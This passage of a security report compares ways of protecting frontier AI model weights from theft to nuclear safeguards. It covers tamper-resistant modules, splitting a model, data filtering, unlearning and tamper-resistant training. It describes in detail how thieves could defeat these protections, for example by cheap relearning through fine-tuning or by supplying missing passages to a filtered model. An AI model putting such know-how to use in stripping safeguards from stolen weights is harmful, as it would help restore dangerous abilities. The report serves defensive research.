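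A manufacturer could go further and build the weights permanently into the circuits of a chip, so that the customer's machine would contain no file to copy. Someone who stole the chip could run the model but would have only one working copy, and the owner could notice that the chip was missing. To duplicate the weights, the thief would have to take the chip apart and read its microscopic structure, which only a well-equipped laboratory could do. But the developer and the chip factory would still hold the weights in their design files, so a thief would target those files instead. The owner also could not update the model on the chip. Because chips take months to make, a leading model might lose much of its lead over open models before the first chip was in use.

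### The secure weight module

*AI Security Priorities*, a July 2026 research agenda by Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, proposes a secure weight module, which it describes as specialised, tamper-resistant hardware to protect weights against theft or misuse. The agenda draws on the views of more than 20 experts and leaders from industry, government and civil society, who ranked the module eighth in importance for AI security and the wider use of TEEs fourth.

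In its full form, such a module would store the weights and do all computation on them internally. It would accept prompts and return answers, but have no command for exporting the weights. Banks already protect encryption keys this way, in sealed devices that use a key on request but never reveal it.

The module would differ from a TEE mainly in having one fixed function. A TEE is part of a general-purpose processor and runs whatever program its owner loads, including a faulty one that leaks the weights. The module would give an intruder or a dishonest employee much less to exploit. Most TEEs are not designed to protect against someone opening the case, but the module would need to do so, for instance by erasing its keys.

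The difficulty is scale, because a bank's device guards only a few short keys, while a sealed case for a trillion-parameter model would have to hold about 15 H100s and let out nearly 20 kilowatts of heat without giving a thief a way in. The links between the accelerators would have to run inside the case or carry only encrypted data. The owner would also need secure ways to load new weights and keep backups, since a thief would otherwise attack those. Gekker and colleagues call on others to "design and build" the module, so it is still a research goal that developers cannot yet install.

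### Denying access or lowering value

Encryption, TEEs and the secure weight module all deny a thief access to the weights. In Bunn's model of nuclear theft, they would lower the chance of acquiring the material, as a vault does, but would not make it less useful, as dilution does. A thief who gets the key has the complete model, with no loss of capability. He can also copy the encrypted file now and wait for the key to leak. Encryption is still worth using, because it takes few resources and can be extremely strong.

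Dividing a model comes closer to lowering its attractiveness, provided the missing part is expensive to rebuild. A thief without the means to retrain the model would be much like a thief with diluted uranium and no enrichment plant. The tests have been small, so it is uncertain whether any current method achieves this.

| Method | Largest model tested | Hardest attempt to defeat it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
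| NNSplitter, in the trial by Ahn and colleagues | 0.9 billion parameters | Training on 1,000 images | Full recovery |
| SLIP | 7 billion | Ten passes of training, on a 2.7-billion model | Resisted if the owner withheld 2.5 to 8% |
| LoREnc | 8 billion | Training on 100,000 images, on a 0.9-billion model | Three quarters of the loss regained |
| ConvShatter | Small image networks | Copying the model with the help of the disguised weights | Worse than querying alone |
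| Soft locks | 2.7 billion | Imitating the hardware in software | Model runs at about half speed |
| LLA | 8 billion | Two-hour search for the key | At most 38% of positions with the longest keys |

Nobody can safely predict how these results would change for much larger models. A model with a trillion parameters is 125 times larger than the largest in the table, and about 370 times larger than the largest that anyone tried to repair by retraining. Li and colleagues expect larger models to be easier to protect, because they depend more heavily on a few unusual values that an owner can lock. But they also cite a finding that a language model with 13 billion parameters lost little ability when researchers removed a quarter of its layers. If a model can work without a quarter of its layers, a thief who is missing 2 per cent of it may also find it easy to repair.

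Dividing a model also helps only if the thief cannot take both parts. In SLIP, the trusted computer needs the original matrices to prepare its masks, so someone who broke into it would get everything the division was meant to withhold. The developer would have to put the parts under different administrators, in different buildings if possible, and make sure no complete copy remained from training. SLIP, LoREnc and LLA all apply to finished models, so they do not protect a model during training, when the complete weights are spread over thousands of accelerators and the developer saves copies regularly.

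A developer choosing between these methods would need to know how much of the model's ability a thief could regain for each million dollars spent on retraining. Researchers could measure this by withholding a few per cent of a large open model and letting a well-funded team try to restore it. Until someone has run this test, a developer that divides its model would be unwise to relax its other security.

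## Removing dangerous abilities from a model before it can be stolen

A developer can also try to produce a model that lacks a dangerous ability, so that a thief who takes every weight still doesn't get it. Of the ways to make stolen weights less useful, this comes closest to diluting uranium, because it changes the weights themselves and leaves no key for the thief to find. The protection in both cases depends on how hard it is to reverse, whether by enriching the uranium again or by restoring the model's ability through further training, which is called relearning.

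### Leaving material out of the training data

A language model picks up most of its factual knowledge in pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict ordinary text. Filtering removes documents on a dangerous subject before that stage begins. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters, which they trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their target was an area of biology relevant to weapons, and they measured it with public exam questions that stand in for the truly dangerous knowledge. The filter had two stages:

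1. A program searched every document for 6,178 technical terms. More than nine in ten documents contained at most one of them and stayed in.
2. A small language model read the remaining documents and removed those it rated as likely to be about the subject.

The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed everything the word search had caught, about 8 per cent of the main training documents. Every version added less than 1 per cent to the computing needed for training.

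The unfiltered model answered 43 per cent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, and the strictly filtered model answered 35 per cent. Guessing would give 25 per cent. In a harder version, which did not show the four options together, the unfiltered model scored 36 per cent and the filtered one 24 per cent, no better than chance. The filtered model's average score on four general tests was only slightly lower, at 55.5 per cent compared with 56.1.

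O'Brien and colleagues then attacked their own models by training them on 305 million tokens about the removed subject, in 10,000 steps, each of which adjusts the weights once. They report substantial resistance throughout, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. But they concede that the attack used few tokens, about 0.055 per cent as many as the original training, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost.

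In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed single words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. This spares useful text, since only about half the tokens in the documents a coarser filter removed were medical. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. When whole documents were removed, the fraction was about 1/30. These figures measure how weak the model is at medicine before an attack. They are a poor guide to how hard the ability would be to restore, because a thief starts with a model that already handles language well and has to add only the missing subject.

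Outsiders can rarely judge how well developers filter the training data of commercial models. O'Brien and colleagues note that several leading developers mention removing harmful material but none says exactly what it removed or how it checked the result. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering out personal data and sexual content, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms to future work.

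### Removing knowledge after training

Unlearning is cheaper for a developer that already has a finished model. The developer trains the model a little further so that it does badly on one subject but as well as before on the rest. A widely used method called RMU pushes the model's internal values towards random ones when it processes text on the unwanted subject, and keeps them nearly unchanged for other text.

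Further training can undo unlearning. In Rathi and Radford's tests, the RMU model began with a much larger error on medical text than any filtered model, yet it needed only one-thirteenth as many tokens to recover as the model with words and phrases removed. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) reports that no method tested withstood 200 training steps of eight examples each. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026), some well-known methods slowed relearning under certain settings, but none prevented it once the attackers had tried enough settings. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), this is likely because unlearning mostly hides knowledge instead of erasing it.

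A developer that still controls the weights can repeat the unlearning with little effort whenever the knowledge returns, but a thief has no reason to do so. Unlearning also leaves the developer with an earlier, complete version of the model, which a thief may find before the unlearned one. Filtering the training data avoids this problem because no copy saved during training has learned from the removed material.

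### Training a model to resist modification

Another approach is to prepare the model for the attack. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced a method called TAR, which starts from a model that has already been through unlearning or a similar treatment. The software simulates an attacker who trains the model on the forbidden subject, checks how far the attack succeeded, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would succeed less. It repeats this many times, looking for weights θ that minimise:

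λ₁ × average of L₁(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × L₂(θ)

L₁ is high when a simulated attack has worked, and L₂ is high when the model has lost useful abilities. The two λ values set the balance between them. The choice of L₁ mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues maximised the attacker's error, the model blocked the first few steps of the attack, but the attacker then recovered quickly. Making the model's predictions as uncertain as possible instead hindered the simulated attack from start to finish.

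The TAR paper tested its safeguard against up to 26 attacks and reported that it resisted hundreds of steps of further training, far more than twelve other safeguards managed. The paper assumed an attacker with a limited budget, such as 500 steps, who would not spend a significant share of the original training cost. But according to O'Brien and colleagues, two later studies found that TAR struggled against further training and made the model less fluent and worse at unrelated subjects.

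Newer work reports progress, though against light attacks. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) describes a test on a model with 7 billion parameters. Unlearning had reduced its accuracy on questions about the dangerous subject to 26 per cent, close to chance. Relearning with 60 examples raised it to 63 per cent without the paper's new protection and to 36 per cent with it. O'Brien and colleagues used about 80,000 examples in their attack, so a thief could easily use far more than 60.

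Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, built the resistance in during pretraining. They filtered out the most medical fifth of the training text, then used some of what they had removed to push the model the other way. After every 50 ordinary steps came one step that made it worse at medicine. In simplified form, the two kinds of step are:

ordinary step: θ → θ − η × (gradient of the error on the remaining text)

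suppression step: θ → θ + c × η × (gradient of the error on medical text)

The gradient is the direction in which the error grows fastest, η is the step size, and c, between 3 and 5 in the main tests, makes the suppression steps larger. For the largest model, with about 1 billion parameters, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to match the unfiltered model at predicting such text, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The model's general performance barely fell, but it became somewhat worse at biology, the subject closest to medicine.

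A twentyfold improvement is large, but 2.09 million tokens is only about as much text as fifteen long novels. The test may also make recovery look too easy, because a model can learn the style of medical articles before it can answer medical questions. On those questions, the suppressed model still scored lower than the model with filtering alone when the attack ended.

### The cost of relearning compared with re-enrichment

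The clearest figures on the cost of reversing data filtering come from protein language models. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained models on protein sequences, leaving out those from viruses. Filtering made the models worse at tasks involving virus proteins but barely changed their performance on other proteins. Further training on the missing sequences restored the lost performance. For the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 accelerator and cost $47 to $79.

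The table compares these results with the separative work a state would have to redo after diluting HEU with natural uranium. The shares for the AI models are calculated from published token counts and computing figures.

| Treatment | Effort spent on reversing it | Share of original effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEU diluted to 4.95% | 43 SWU per kg | 22% | Full recovery |
| HEU diluted to 19.75% | 16 SWU per kg | 8% | Full recovery |
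| Filtering, protein model, 3 billion parameters | About 0.8 to 1.3 billion tokens | 0.25 to 0.4% | Recovery |
| Filtering, language model, 6.9 billion | 305 million tokens | 0.055% | Resistance reported |
| Filtering and suppression, language model, 1 billion | 2.09 million tokens | 0.01% | Recovery |
| Removing words and phrases, same size | 0.23 million tokens | 0.001% | Recovery |
| Filtering and RMU, same size | 0.15 million tokens | 0.0007% | Recovery |
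| Filtering alone, same size | 0.10 million tokens | 0.0005% | Recovery |

The AI rows use different subjects and different definitions of recovery, so they are not a reliable ranking of the methods. Researchers also disagree about the second AI row. Maiwald and colleagues treat 305 million tokens, costing about $50, as enough to undo the filtering, while O'Brien and colleagues present it as an amount their models withstood. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, the 0.055 per cent figure is a minimum.

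Even the highest AI figure is about a twentieth of the share of the work that a state must redo after dilution to 19.75 per cent, the weaker of the two dilutions. If the same shares applied to a model that cost $200 million to train, relearning would cost between $1,000 and $800,000. Reversing a safeguard as strong as dilution to 19.75 per cent would cost $16 million, and reversing one as strong as dilution to 4.95 per cent would cost $44 million.

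For a sub-state group, the difference in equipment matters more than the difference in percentages. Diluting uranium stops such a group because it has no centrifuges to enrich it again. Retraining a model to recover a removed ability requires no industrial plant, and a group that trains only a small add-on needs little beyond the accelerators it uses to run the stolen model.

The group may lack the right text to train on. O'Brien and colleagues think this could become the main bottleneck. They cite a cost of more than $200,000 for the collection of documents and questions they used, and expect a dangerous collection to be harder to assemble because it would take expertise. All the attacks described here started with suitable data, so they leave out what may be the largest expense. The argument is good for a group without specialists, the kind of thief a capable model would help most, but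 weak for a state, which can employ specialists and may already have the documents.

It is also unclear how these results change with model size. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their original training to recover. In Glarou and Jaggi's figures, the share also falls, even with suppression, from about 0.017 per cent for their smallest model to 0.01 per cent for their largest. Maiwald and colleagues found the opposite for protein models. A model with a trillion parameters would be about 145 times larger than the largest filtered model in these experiments. Rathi and Radford warn that very capable models might learn a dangerous subject from the few passages a filter misses.

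### What filtering cannot remove

A thief can get around filtering without retraining the model by giving it the missing information. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer along with each question, the models did well. Circuit breaking, a treatment after training that disrupts a model's processing of dangerous text, prevented this. But when they combined further training with the supplied passages, every defence failed. They point out that someone who can find such passages can also read them without a model, so the model may add little. It may add more if the thief wants it to explain the material or combine it with other knowledge.

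Useful and dangerous knowledge also overlap. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of computer security, where attackers and defenders need much the same skills. A developer that filtered out these skills would lose a product many customers want, and its model could no longer help fix the software a thief might attack. The paper also raises the question of whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless training data. If they can, filtering by subject matter will not remove them all.

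The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering training data seems to work better for removing broad areas of knowledge than for preventing narrow behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues tested another team's model, which had been trained on text without toxic and harmful material. Compared with an unfiltered model, it was only slightly harder to train further to comply with harmful requests, and it was more vulnerable to some prompts. They suspect that a willingness to help with such requests requires no precise knowledge, so there is no particular set of documents to leave out to prevent it.

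General ability is the hardest to remove. A state that steals a leading model may want it for writing software, analysing intelligence or speeding up its own AI research, and these uses depend on the same reasoning and programming skills that make the model worth selling. Uranium-235 diluted for a power reactor still releases its energy there, so its owner keeps most of its usefulness, but a developer that removed reasoning or programming from a model would have little left to sell.

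### Weaker models at less secure sites

A developer could instead keep its best model in a few well-guarded data centres and run a less capable one everywhere else. This would resemble converting research reactors, where operators accept a small loss of performance so that a lightly guarded campus no longer holds highly enriched uranium.

Rathi and Radford propose a related division by user, in which the public would get a filtered version and trusted users the full one. They add that the developer would not have to train twice, since it could put the removed material back late in training at reasonable cost, though they expect this to remain quite expensive for an adversary. These two claims are in some tension, because a thief with the same text and enough accelerators could do what the developer does. The protection again depends on the thief lacking the text or the accelerators. Maiwald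 and colleagues describe another way to get two versions from one training run, in which the developer concentrates the dangerous knowledge in a small part of the weights and deletes that part before release.

Both ideas are about who may use a model, but a developer could also use them to decide where each version is kept. It could put the filtered version in rented or foreign data centres and send trusted users' requests to guarded ones that hold the full version. This would help mainly against thieves interested in the removed subject, because the filtered version would still have nearly all the general ability that a state wants.

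Putting a smaller model at the less secure sites would protect more than removing a subject from the full model, because a short course of further training can restore a missing subject but can't turn a small model into a large one. The thief would have to train a large model himself or, if the developer sells access to its own, distil one from the answers. Customers served from the less secure sites would get poorer answers, however, and a company under pressure from rivals may not accept that. The developer would also have to delete every old copy of the full model from those sites, including backups, just as a converted reactor still needs guards until its last HEU fuel has left.
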